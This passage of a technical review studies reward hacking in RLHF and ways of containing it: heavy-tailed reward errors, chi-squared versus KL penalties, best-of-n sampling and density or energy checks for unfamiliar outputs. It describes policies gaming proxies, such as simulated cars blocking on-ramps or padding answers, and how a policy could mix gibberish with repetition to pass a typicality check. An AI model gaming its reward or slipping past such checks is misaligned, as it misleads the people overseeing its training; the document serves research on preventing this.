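Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model from OpenAssistant. The OpenAssistant model's rewards for random strings of tokens looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's rewards for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Starling's rewards for 30,000 random strings were harder to interpret and included an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

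Samples of that size reveal little about outputs as rare as one in a billion, so the team also searched for high-scoring strings with a method designed for attacking language models. The best string scored only 2.24, and Llama gave it such a low probability that putting 1% of a policy on it would require 13.35 nats for a gain of 0.026 points. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, but it provides some evidence that the catastrophic case was not easy to reach.

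The result is hard to reconcile with the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured, since light-tailed, independent errors would have prevented it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of quality, so a policy that gains reward through error also picks up features that people dislike. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

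Existence theorems don't show which policies training will find. A run that samples a million outputs has about one chance in a thousand of sampling y, and it can't reinforce an output that it never samples, although it might reach y through more common outputs with a similar flaw. Developers can also rule out the catastrophic case by bounding the reward. This has a drawback where extreme outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that would learn to ignore huge gains and losses.

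### A bound on true reward

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward function that has a positive correlation r with true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. In RLHF, the base policy is the model before it is optimised for the proxy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

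One of their test cases is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. When every car drives like a human, higher average speed correlates with shorter commutes, so it is a reasonable proxy. But the autonomous cars trained to maximise it learned to block the on-ramps, which kept the highway fast and left the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely. The definition fits this case well, but it is strict. A policy whose true reward has peaked and is falling doesn't count as hacking until its true reward drops below the base policy's.

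Let G be the policy's gain in true reward over the base policy and G̃ its gain in proxy reward, each in units of that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

G ≥ (1/r) × [G̃ − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

The bound comes from writing the standardised proxy as r times the standardised true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder. Under the base policy, the remainder has unit variance and is uncorrelated with true reward. A new policy can raise the remainder's mean, but the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the rise to √χ². The remainder therefore contributes at most √(1 − r²)√χ² to the proxy gain. Subtracting this maximum from the proxy gain and dividing by r gives the bound.

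The bound can be exact. Suppose that true reward has a standard deviation of 1 under the starting model, and that the proxy matches it everywhere except at y, whose true reward is zero. The error at y adds 10⁻⁹ × 10,000² = 0.1 to the proxy's variance, so the proxy's standard deviation is 1.049 and its correlation with true reward, r, is 0.953. The proxy gain is 100 / 1.049 = 95.3 standard deviations. The worst-case term is √(1 − r²) × √100,000 = 0.3015 × 316.2, which is also 95.3. The bound therefore guarantees only that the true gain is at least zero, and the actual gain is zero, even though most developers would be happy with a correlation of 0.953.

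The same inequality explains why limiting chi-squared divergence works better than limiting KL divergence when proxy reward is heavy-tailed. Mean proxy reward can rise by at most its standard deviation times √χ², so if the variance is finite, a small chi-squared divergence allows only a small gain. Many heavy-tailed distributions have finite variance, but limiting KL divergence would not bound the gain for them.

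The bound suggests maximising proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²), so a better proxy needs a weaker penalty. If the right-hand side of the bound is positive, true reward must have improved. Laidlaw and colleagues do not guarantee that any policy can make it positive, and calculating it requires r, which has to be estimated from the true reward on a sample of the base policy's behaviour.

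### Counting states as well as actions

For a chatbot answering a single prompt, it is enough to compare the probabilities of responses. An agent that acts over many steps also changes the situations it will face later. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore apply the bound to *occupancy measures*, which record how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × the expected sum of γᵗ over every step t at which the agent is in state s and takes action a,

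where γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight.

In Laidlaw and colleagues' insulin simulator, the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy trained on it gave slightly less insulin than the base policy would have in the same state. Its actions stayed close to the base policy's, but the simulated patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. They prove that penalties on action probabilities alone cannot, in general, guarantee anything about true reward over many steps.

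Occupancy ratios have no formula in a complex environment, so the team estimates them with a discriminator, a network d that learns to tell the policy's state-action pairs from the base policy's. It minimises

the policy's average of log(1 + e^(−d)) + the base policy's average of log(1 + e^d),

which is lowest when d equals the logarithm of the occupancy ratio. Each pair's reward then falls by an amount proportional to e^d, and training alternates between the discriminator and the policy. This is a density check that needs no density model, only samples from both policies. But where the base policy has left no samples, the discriminator has to extrapolate.

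The table gives the median true reward over five runs with the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better. The occupancy columns use state-action pairs.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Action KL | Action χ² | Occupancy KL | Occupancy χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
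| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as action | same as action |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Occupancy penalties beat action penalties in all four environments where the two differ. In the pandemic and glucose simulators, the action penalties barely improved on the base policy or did worse. The evidence for chi-squared over KL is weaker. In RLHF the gap was 0.13 points, which is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27, and the "true" reward was itself a larger reward model. The best pandemic result from any penalty, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on states alone.

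Laidlaw and colleagues picked the best penalty weights by looking at true reward, which a developer can't do. It may therefore matter more that chi-squared penalties tended to work over a wider range of weights.

### Coverage and pessimism

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, arrive at chi-squared from the theory of learning from a fixed dataset. Their central quantity is coverage, the average density ratio over a policy's own outputs:

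C(π) = average of π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) = 1 + χ².

They define the divergence with an extra factor of one half, which only rescales the penalty weight. A low C means the starting model often produces the kind of output the policy favours, so comparisons drawn from the starting model contain evidence about that output. If a policy always gives an answer that the starting model gives 5% of the time, its C is 20. The policy that puts 1% on y has a C of about 100,000.

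Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error over the starting model's outputs. By Cauchy-Schwarz again, the reward model's average error over the policy's outputs is at most √(C × ε²). For y, ε² is 0.1, so this bound is √(100,000 × 0.1) = 100, which equals the entire false gain.

*Pessimism* means judging a policy by the lowest reward that the data leave plausible, so that it gets no credit for high scores where the evidence is thin. A penalty of βC achieves this. The policy might gain up to ε√C from errors, but it pays βC, and the difference can never exceed ε²/(4β), however far the policy strays. Up to constants, the policy's shortfall in true reward against any rival policy with coverage C* is then at most

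ε√C* + βC* + ε²/β.

The second term is the performance lost by being cautious, and the third is the remaining overoptimisation. Setting β near ε/√C* reduces the sum to the order of ε√C*. The trained policy does nearly as well as the best policy that the data cover well, but it isn't guaranteed to match a better policy that they cover poorly.

KL regularisation can't offer this guarantee, because its optimal policy can multiply an output's probability under the reference model by up to about e^(R/β), where R is the range of the reward and β is the regularisation coefficient. With chi-squared regularisation, the limit is about 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are about 22,000 for KL and 11 for chi-squared.

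Huang and colleagues illustrate the gap with a prompt that has four possible answers. The starting model gives a safe answer, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare answers, one worth 1 and the other 0, each have probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. The fourth answer has the remaining probability and is worth 0. Quite often the data contain neither rare answer, so they provide no evidence about which one is good. Suppose the reward model rates the worthless one as the good one, with n = 10,000 and β = 0.05. The KL-regularised policy then gives the worthless rare answer 69% of the time, while the chi-squared version gives it at most 0.2% of the time. A larger β would make the KL policy give that answer less often, but they also construct a harder case in which the KL policy fails for every choice of β.

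Their training method changes one line of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy directly on comparisons. It replaces the logarithm of the density ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm. They tested both methods on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter model and GPT-4o as the judge. After one pass over the data with β = 0.05, the usual setting, the win rates against a baseline were 56.5% for the new method and 55.8% for DPO, a difference well within the noise. After four passes with the same β, they were 48.0% and 38.0%. With β = 0.005 and four passes, the new method still won 51.6% of the time, while DPO won 0.5%. The new method is clearly less sensitive to bad settings, but overtraining still lowered its win rate from 56.5% to 48.0% at the usual β.

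Chi-squared can also be far too severe. The discussion of KL described a policy that always opens with a harmless ten-token phrase, where each token has a starting probability of 10%. Its KL divergence is 23 nats, but its chi-squared divergence is 10¹⁰, a hundred thousand times that of the policy that writes y. Density ratios multiply across tokens, so ordinary changes of style in long responses can count as almost uncovered.

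### The cap built into best-of-n

Best-of-n limits the density ratio without a penalty. It can return an output only if that output is among its n draws, which happens with probability at most n times the output's starting probability, however high its proxy reward. Best-of-1,000 would return y at most once in a million prompts, so y would add at most 0.01 points to the mean proxy reward. Returning y 1% of the time would take about ten million draws per prompt.

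Since no ratio exceeds n, coverage can't exceed n either, and the average error over the selected outputs is at most √(n × ε²). Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, combine this risk with the opposite one, that the draws contain nothing good. Up to constants, the shortfall against a rival policy is at most

R × C* × log(R/ε) / n + √(n × ε²).

Drawing more samples shrinks the first term but increases the second. Even with the best choice of n, the shortfall scales with ε^(2/3), while the pessimistic method's scales with ε. If ε is 0.01 and constants are ignored, the shortfall is 0.046 for best-of-n and 0.01 for the pessimistic method. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can't improve on the ε^(2/3) rate in general, and that no method can guarantee a shortfall below a quarter of ε√C*. Best-of-n nearly matches the pessimistic rate when the rival policy's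 largest density ratio, not just its average, is small.

They also propose a pessimistic way to choose among draws. It gives each draw a weight of max(0, (r − λ)/β), with λ set so that the weights average one, then accepts each draw in turn with probability proportional to its weight. The weight rises only linearly with the score and has a ceiling of about R/β, so further draws stop adding risk.

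In practice, the pessimistic method improved on best-of-n with a weak reward model but did worse with a good one. Huang and colleagues tested both methods on grade-school maths problems with 8,192 draws, using Phi-3-Mini as the starting model. With the smallest reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the starting model, while the pessimistic method, with its β tuned, left it about level. With the largest, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. When Mistral-7B was the starting model, the gap with the same large reward model was wider, at 63.7% for best-of-n against 53.2% for the pessimistic method.

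### Accurate on average, and under which distribution

All the chi-squared guarantees assume that the reward model is accurate on average over the starting model's outputs, stated as either a high correlation or a small ε². A developer who downloads a reward model trained on another system's outputs has no particular reason to believe that this assumption holds. The 2024 guarantee for learning from comparisons also assumes that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, and it contains a factor that grows as e^(2R). Huang and colleagues prove that without the Bradley-Terry assumption, no method can offer the same kind of guarantee.

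The guarantee allows errors on common outputs even when the assumption holds. Suppose again that the starting model pads 5% of its answers, and that the reward model overrates each of those by 2 points. Then ε² is at least 0.05 × 2² = 0.2. A policy that writes only padded answers has C = 20, so the permitted error is √(20 × 0.2) = 2 points, the full amount of the overrating. A limit on the density ratio strict enough to forbid a twentyfold increase would also forbid most useful training.

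When errors are rare, the correlation is hard to measure. A test sample of a million outputs would miss y with a probability of 99.9%. The developer would then record a correlation of 1 instead of the true 0.953, and would wrongly conclude from the bound that a policy with no true gain had gained 100 standard deviations.

A hard cap on the ratio gives a weaker guarantee that doesn't depend on the reward model. If the starting model does something harmful once in a billion responses, best-of-1,000 sampling will do it at most once in a million, even if the reward model has always scored it incorrectly.

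## Why a likelihood model can rate unfamiliar data as likely

A density check assumes that a density model gives unfamiliar data a low density. The best-known evidence against this assumption comes from Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), who trained generative models on one set of images and measured the likelihood the models gave to another set in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*. In several pairings, the models gave the second set a higher likelihood than the set they were trained on.

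### House numbers under a model of animals and vehicles

The main model was Glow, an invertible neural network f that turns an image x into a vector z with a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. The density of x follows from the change-of-variables formula

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|,

where the last term corrects for how much f stretches the space around x. The team trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They reported bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log density divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

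A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.464 bits per dimension on held-out CIFAR-10 images and 2.389 on SVHN images, where fewer bits mean higher likelihood. Each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the average gap is about 3,300 bits, or 2,290 nats, per image. The whole SVHN distribution had shifted, so a few odd images can't explain the gap. A Glow model trained on clothing pictures likewise rated handwritten digits as more likely than clothing, at 1.833 bits per dimension against 2.958. Two other kinds of model showed the same effect, including PixelCNN, which predicts an image piece by piece much as a language model predicts tokens. However, a Glow model trained on SVHN did not rate CIFAR-10 images as more likely than SVHN images. The CIFAR-10 model gave the highest likelihood to images of a single flat colour, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

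Averaging five separately trained models left the gap almost unchanged, as did holding the stretching term constant. The gap was there throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain the result by the spread of the data. If two datasets have the same mean, a second-order expansion of log p around that mean gives, in one dimension,

average log p over the new data − average log p over the training data ≈ ½ × (log p)″ × (new variance − training variance).

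Near a peak, the second derivative of the log-likelihood is negative, so data with smaller variance get a higher likelihood. SVHN's pixel variances, summed over each colour channel, are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6, compared with 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. The researchers write that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. Small differences add up over many dimensions. Under a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, data with variance 0.5 gain 0.25 nats per dimension over data with variance 1, or 768 nats in total. The researchers tested the explanation by moving pixels towards mid-grey, which reduces their variance, and the likelihood of both datasets rose. They call the expansion crude, and they worked it out in full only for the constant-stretch version of Glow.

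A more general analysis, which *Resultant* (2024) describes as representative, needs no expansion. It splits the KL divergence into likelihood and entropy terms, the same split used for the KL penalty. Data with a large KL divergence from the model can still get a high average likelihood if they have low enough entropy. The outputs of a policy that has collapsed onto a few predictable responses can therefore score higher on a plain density check than the starting model's own samples.

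### The most likely point that never occurs

A standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but samples almost never fall near there. The squared distance of a sample from the centre is the sum of 1,000 squared normal variables, each averaging 1, so it averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. Samples therefore lie about √1000 ≈ 31.6 from the centre, with about 95% between 30.2 and 33.0. The log density at distance r is r²/2 below its value at the centre, so it is about 500 nats higher at the centre than at a typical sample. Yet the chance that a sample falls within a distance of 1 from the centre is below 10⁻¹²⁰⁰, because that region has almost no volume.

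The thin shell at 31.6 is the *typical set*, defined in general as the set of points whose −log p(x) is within a small margin of the distribution's entropy. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) suggests that SVHN images have high density under the CIFAR-10 model but lie outside its typical set, which would explain why the model never generates house numbers. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) gives a related explanation, in which the density is very high around a low-dimensional region that contains almost no probability. The paper combines the likelihood with an estimate of the local dimension to detect such cases.

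A language model can also rate text unlike its typical samples as more likely than those samples. Suppose that at each of 100 positions, one favoured token has a probability of 0.5 and fifty others have 0.01 each. A typical sample contains about 50 favoured tokens and has a log-probability of 50 × log 0.5 + 50 × log 0.01 = −265 nats. The text made up only of favoured tokens has a log-probability of −69 nats, which is 196 nats higher, though the model would write it about once in 10³⁰ attempts.

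Other researchers attribute these high likelihoods to badly fitted models. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives a simple example in which a normal curve fitted to data peaks at 0, a point that is highly atypical of the true distribution. But *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) found that a generalised typicality test worked well on the usual image pairs, so the earlier failures need not mean that the models were badly fitted. *Resultant* describes the cause as unresolved. The cause matters for a density check because a badly fitted model could improve with more data, whereas a mismatch between density and typicality would remain.

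### A perfect model can still rank points wrongly

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even the exact density doesn't settle which points are unusual. Density is probability per unit of volume, and volume depends on the coordinates that describe the data. For an invertible map z = g(x) in one dimension,

p_Z(g(x)) = p_X(x) / |g′(x)|.

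Suppose a variable x between 0 and 1 has density 2x. The density is 0.2 at x = 0.1 and 1.8 at x = 0.9, so a check that flags the lowest-density region containing 5% of the probability flags every x below √0.05 = 0.224. If we describe the same variable by z = x², the density becomes 2x / 2x = 1 everywhere, and the check can't separate any value from the rest. If we use z = x⁴ instead, the density becomes 2x / 4x³ = 1/(2x²), which is 50 at x = 0.1 and 0.62 at x = 0.9, so the check flags every x above √0.95 = 0.975. The events and their probabilities are the same in all three descriptions, but the check flags the lowest values of x in the first and the highest in the last.

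Le Lan and Dinh prove that a continuous, invertible change of coordinates can give the points almost any density ranking. In two or more dimensions, a map can swap the densities of a normal point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Typicality tests have the same weakness because they too depend on the density. This matters even if nobody chooses coordinates to fool a detector, because cameras, compression and learned features all produce coordinates that nobody chose for anomaly detection.

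The argument doesn't carry over directly to text, because relabelling discrete strings doesn't change their probabilities. Le Lan and Dinh point to a related problem, which is that an output's familiarity depends on which outputs one counts as the same. Suppose a starting model refuses a request 1% of the time, always with the same stock sentence, and gives a correct explanation 30% of the time, spread evenly over a million wordings. The refusal has a probability of 10⁻², and each wording of the explanation has a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁷. The refusal is more than 30,000 times as familiar as an explanation if we measure familiarity by the probability of the exact string, but the explanation is 30 times as familiar as the refusal if we measure it by the probability of the meaning. A reward model's score depends on something closer to meaning, so low string probability can be weak evidence that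 the score is unreliable.

### Length and repetition

In text, the crudest distortion comes from length. Each token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so longer texts are less likely almost regardless of content. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, fine-tuned Llama 2 models on posts from the 20 Newsgroups collection and used the log-probability to detect other kinds of text. Against SST-2, whose texts are much shorter, the 7-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.008, meaning that it gave the unfamiliar text a higher probability than the newsgroup post in over 99% of pairs. Against RTE, another collection of shorter texts, the AUROC was 0.063.

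Repetition also inflates likelihood. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) found that choosing text to maximise its likelihood produces loops and overly generic language. Once a sentence has appeared twice, a language model assigns a high probability to a third copy. A policy exploiting a reward model's bias towards length could therefore pad its answers with repeated sentences without lowering their likelihood much.

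The table gives illustrative figures for four texts, using assumed negative log-likelihoods of 3 nats per token for ordinary prose, 0.1 for a repeated token and 9 for gibberish.

| Text | Tokens | Log-probability | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary long answer | 200 | −600 | 3.0 |
| Ordinary short answer | 20 | −60 | 3.0 |
| The short answer ten times over | 200 | −78 | 0.39 |
| 60 tokens of gibberish, then the short answer seven times | 200 | −612 | 3.06 |

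The short answer repeated ten times has a much higher total log-probability than the ordinary long answer, so it counts as more familiar. A policy that always wrote this repeated text would have zero entropy and a KL divergence of 78 nats from the starting model. The KL penalty would therefore be large even though the plain density check misses the change, but the penalty applies to the policy as a whole and does not show that this particular text is bad.

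### Dividing by the number of tokens

The usual repair for length is to average over tokens. *Perplexity* is the exponential of that average:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × sum of log p(token | earlier tokens)),

where N is the number of tokens. It does carry information about familiarity. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that perplexities under OLMo, an open model, correlate strongly with how often the word sequences occur in its training corpus.

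In the table, averaging gives the two ordinary answers equal scores but makes the repeated one look the most familiar. Averaging also dilutes short anomalies, so ten tokens of gibberish in a 300-token answer raise the average by only 0.2 nats.

Likelihood models can also be biased toward machine-written text. According to *Detecting the Machine* (2026), older open models such as GPT-2 give lower perplexity to text from language models than to human text, so detectors have to treat low perplexity as a sign of machine authorship. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) treats machine text as the reference distribution and human text as the anomaly. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) finds that absolute-likelihood scores rank text by how typical it is under the reference model, and so misclassify fluent, formal human writing as machine output. A policy's fluent prose would therefore tend to pass a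 perplexity check whether or not it deserved its reward, while an excellent answer in an unusual human style would be more likely to be flagged.

### Flagging text that is too likely

A two-sided test also flags data that are more likely than they should be. For a batch of M inputs, Nalisnick and colleagues compute in their 2019 paper

|average of −log p(x) over the batch − entropy of the model|

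and flag the batch if the result exceeds a threshold ε. They estimate the entropy as the average of −log p over the training data. To set ε, they draw many batches of size M from held-out data, compute the statistic for each and take a high quantile of the results.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test detected 42% of two-image SVHN batches and all ten-image ones, at a false positive rate of about 1%. The test is therefore better suited to early stopping, where a developer can pool many outputs from one checkpoint, than to reviewing a single answer.

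The typicality test misses unfamiliar data that have ordinary likelihoods. A PixelCNN trained on clothing gave NotMNIST, a set of images of letters, almost the same spread of likelihoods as it gave clothing, and the test detected only 1% of NotMNIST batches even with 25 images in each. A test that also used features of the images detected every batch of ten, so the model and the images contained evidence of the difference that the likelihood didn't preserve. With Glow trained on celebrity faces, the average likelihood of CIFAR images was closer to the expected value than that of held-out faces.

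For text, a two-sided test on the per-token average would flag the repeated answer in the table, at 0.39 nats, but would pass the mixture of gibberish and repetition, whose average of 3.06 nats is very close to the expected value. If the statistic were part of the reward, a policy could learn to offset improbable text with predictable text in this way. The test may also flag good answers. A policy that has learnt to answer clearly and consistently will probably choose more predictable words than those in random samples from the starting model, and that alone moves its answers out of the typical set.

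### Comparing with a background model

A likelihood ratio asks whether one model explains a text better than another does. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) starts from the claim that background statistics, such as the amount of empty space in an image, swamp the likelihood. Suppose the background x_B and the meaningful foreground x_F contribute separately, and that the main model p and the background model p₀ capture the background equally well. Then

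log p(x) − log p₀(x) = log p(x_F) − log p₀(x_F),

and the background cancels. As *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) describes it, the method trains p₀ on randomly corrupted copies of the data. This adds two settings to tune, and the cancellation fails if the two models differ on the background.

Ratios also avoid the coordinate problem, because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same |g′(x)|, which cancels. Le Lan and Dinh consider this an advantage, but they note that the developer now has to guess what anomalies look like and use that guess as p₀. If the guess is exactly right, the ratio is the best possible test, by the Neyman-Pearson lemma. Using likelihood alone amounts to guessing that anomalies are uniformly distributed, which for text means random characters.

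Zhang and colleagues use a pretrained language model as the background and the same model fine-tuned on the reference data as p. Using the ratio instead of plain likelihood raised the AUROC from 0.008 to 1.000 on the newsgroup test against SST-2. On SNIPS, a set of short requests to a voice assistant, it raised the AUROC from 0.912 to 0.993 when two kinds of request were held back as unfamiliar. The ratio did worse than plain likelihood on spam text messages, at 0.866 against 0.960. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to deliberate misspellings, to which both models assign low likelihood, so the ratio does little to distinguish these messages. On spam in the Enron emails, the ratio did better, at 0.991 against 0.721.

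Hacks like the gymnastics summary, with its "postponees", are more like the misspelt text messages. A likelihood ratio could miss them, although plain likelihood would catch them. Fine-tuning the background model on spam raised the AUROC for text messages to 1.000, but doing the same for reward hacking would require a collection of known hacks, and a density check was attractive mainly because it didn't need such examples. *Trust The Typical* (2026) also objects that these ratios take too much computation and assume that the base model covers every anomaly.

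How well the ratio works can depend on whether it scores the answer alone or the answer given the question. Zhang and colleagues had a chatbot that was fine-tuned for law answer everyday questions about physical objects, then tried to distinguish these questions from legal ones. Scoring the answers alone gave an AUROC of 0.992, but scoring the same answers given their questions gave 0.0045, which means the ratio ranked nearly every pair of everyday and legal questions in the wrong order. With a mathematics model and general reading questions, conditioning on the question instead raised the AUROC, from 0.638 to 0.739. A density check on a reward model would normally score the response given the prompt, and these results don't show when that is a good choice.

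### Fitting the density to learned features

A developer can also measure density on a network's internal representation of a text. In the simplest version, the developer averages the vectors for all the tokens in each text, fits a Gaussian to the averages for known texts, and flags a new text if its average is a large Mahalanobis distance from that Gaussian. The Gaussian fitted inside a reward model is a special case.

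Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, compared such methods with perplexity on generated text. They took a summariser trained on BBC news articles and gave it Reddit posts, chat dialogues and articles from other news outlets. A detector had to tell from the output whether the input was of an unfamiliar kind. They repeated the test with an English-to-French translation model and eight kinds of unfamiliar source text. The table gives the AUROC for scores computed on the outputs.

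| Method | CNN/Daily Mail | Newsroom | Reddit | Chat dialogues | Summaries, mean | Translations, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.417 | 0.529 | 0.826 | 0.779 | 0.638 | 0.723 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.627 | 0.874 | 0.971 | 0.970 | 0.860 | 0.715 |
| AP-OOD | 0.935 | 0.944 | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.964 | 0.774 |

Perplexity did worse than guessing on CNN and Daily Mail articles, the unfamiliar inputs most similar to BBC news. When the cut-off was set so that 95% of familiar inputs passed, the share of unfamiliar inputs that also passed averaged 63% for perplexity, 42% for Mahalanobis distance and 16% for AP-OOD.

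AP-OOD improves on plain Mahalanobis distance because averaging a text's token vectors can hide an anomaly. For example, a familiar text with token vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and an unfamiliar one with (−1, 1) and (1, −1) both average to (0, 0). AP-OOD learns a set of directions and, for each one, takes a weighted average that favours the tokens furthest along it. It then sums the squared differences between these averages and the corresponding averages for the whole reference collection. With equal weights and as many directions as dimensions, AP-OOD reduces to Mahalanobis distance.

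In translation, perplexity came close to the feature-based methods and slightly beat Mahalanobis distance. Hofmann and colleagues explain that a source sentence leaves a translator little choice of words, so surprising words suggest that something is wrong. A summary can be worded well in many ways, so a surprising wording may still be a good one. The open-ended answers that reward models usually score are probably more like summaries.

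Learned features don't remove the coordinate problem, since a network's internal space is continuous and another network would stretch it differently. A better fit to the reference data also doesn't guarantee better detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) worsened the fit of the Gaussian behind the Mahalanobis method by moving its covariance towards the identity matrix, and detection improved at every step. A developer therefore can't choose a density model by its likelihood on held-out data alone, and has to test it on the kind of anomaly it is meant to catch. The unfamiliar texts of Hofmann and colleagues are a loose substitute for reward hacks. They are labelled by where the input came from, so a good summary of a Reddit post counts as a case to detect. Also, no policy had been trained to earn reward from any of the outputs.

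## Energy scores and energy-based reward models

Fitting a density model to text takes extra work, and the resulting likelihoods can be a poor guide to which inputs are familiar. An energy score may avoid both problems by reusing a network already trained for another task. An energy is an unnormalised score that is lower where the model assigns higher density, with density proportional to exp(−energy). The constant needed to turn exp(−energy) into a probability density is the same for every input, so a check can rank inputs by energy without computing that constant.

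### A score taken from a classifier

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the score for image classifiers. A classifier with K classes gives an image x one number for each class, called a logit and written f_i(x). The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by dividing each exp(f_i(x)) by the sum of all of them. The standard way to spot an unfamiliar image was to look for a low top probability. Liu and colleagues used the sum instead:

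E(x) = −T × log Σ exp(f_i(x)/T),

where T is a temperature that they recommend leaving at 1. The largest logit dominates the sum. With ten classes and T = 1, the energy is never more than log 10, or 2.3, below minus the largest logit.

Suppose a three-class network gives one image the logits (9, 1, 0) and another the logits (4, −4, −5). The gaps between the logits are the same, so the top probability is 99.95% for both images. The energies differ, at −9 and −4, because energy also depends on how large the logits are. In a real example from the paper, a photograph from CIFAR-10 and a house number from SVHN had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

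The main experiment tested a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, using six other image collections as unfamiliar data. With the cut-off set to accept 95% of familiar images, the top probability let through 51.0% of unfamiliar ones on average, and the energy score let through 33.0%. AUROC rose only from 0.909 with the top probability to 0.919 with the energy score. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with more classes, the energy score still let through 73.6% of unfamiliar images, while a method based on Mahalanobis distance let through 54.0%.

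The energy score distinguished images of house numbers from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.91, on a task where generative models had done poorly. A version of Glow scored 0.64, and the likelihood from JEM, a classifier trained to model the density of images as well as their classes, scored 0.67.

### How the score relates to density

In the conference version of the paper, Liu and colleagues justify the score with the equation

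log p(x) = −E(x)/T − log Z,

where Z is a constant, and conclude that energy is linearly aligned with the log-likelihood. The equation is true of the density that the energy itself defines. But any function defines a density in this way as long as Z is finite, and ordinary classifier training never fits this density to the training images.

The training loss doesn't determine the energy. Adding a number c(x) to all the logits for an image leaves the softmax probabilities, and therefore the loss, unchanged, but lowers the energy by c(x). The two images with energies of −9 and −4 would contribute equally to the loss if they belonged to the same class.

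The revised version omits the equation and cites the failures of generative likelihoods as a reason not to rely on an estimated density. In it, Liu and colleagues argue that training raises the logit of the correct class, which dominates the sum, and so lowers the energy of familiar images. Their experiments on photographs support the claim that training tends to do this. Their conclusion still calls energy scores "provably aligned" with density, however, and the likelihood interpretation has persisted. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) lists it as the theoretical basis of the method.

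The evidence better supports a more modest reading, in which a classifier's logits measure how strongly an image shows each class's features. An image that shows none of them strongly tends to have low logits for every class. A reward model's output has a different meaning.

### From image classes to pairs of summaries

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, moved the score to reward models at the company Scale AI. They treated the two responses to a prompt as two classes and their rewards r₀ and r₁ as the logits:

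S = −log(exp r₀ + exp r₁).

A high S is supposed to mean that the prompt or responses are unlike the training data. The team chose this score partly because it needs only the rewards. Many other detectors need a network's internal activations or training data, which the owner of a reward model may not release.

They tested an open reward model from OpenAssistant, built on the DeBERTa language model, on the summary comparisons published by Stiennon and colleagues. In one experiment they inserted, deleted or replaced words at random with a set probability. At 25%, one sentence ended "whether this juryman vasty relationship can be trombidiid or not". The latest version of the paper also has a test with machine translations of the prompts and responses into French, Spanish and German.

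The table gives averages over the three languages. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence in its choices and its accuracy, after sorting the choices into ten bins by confidence. The AUROC measures how well translated pairs can be told from English ones.

| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC of S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% | – |
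| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% | 0.631 |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% | 0.728 |
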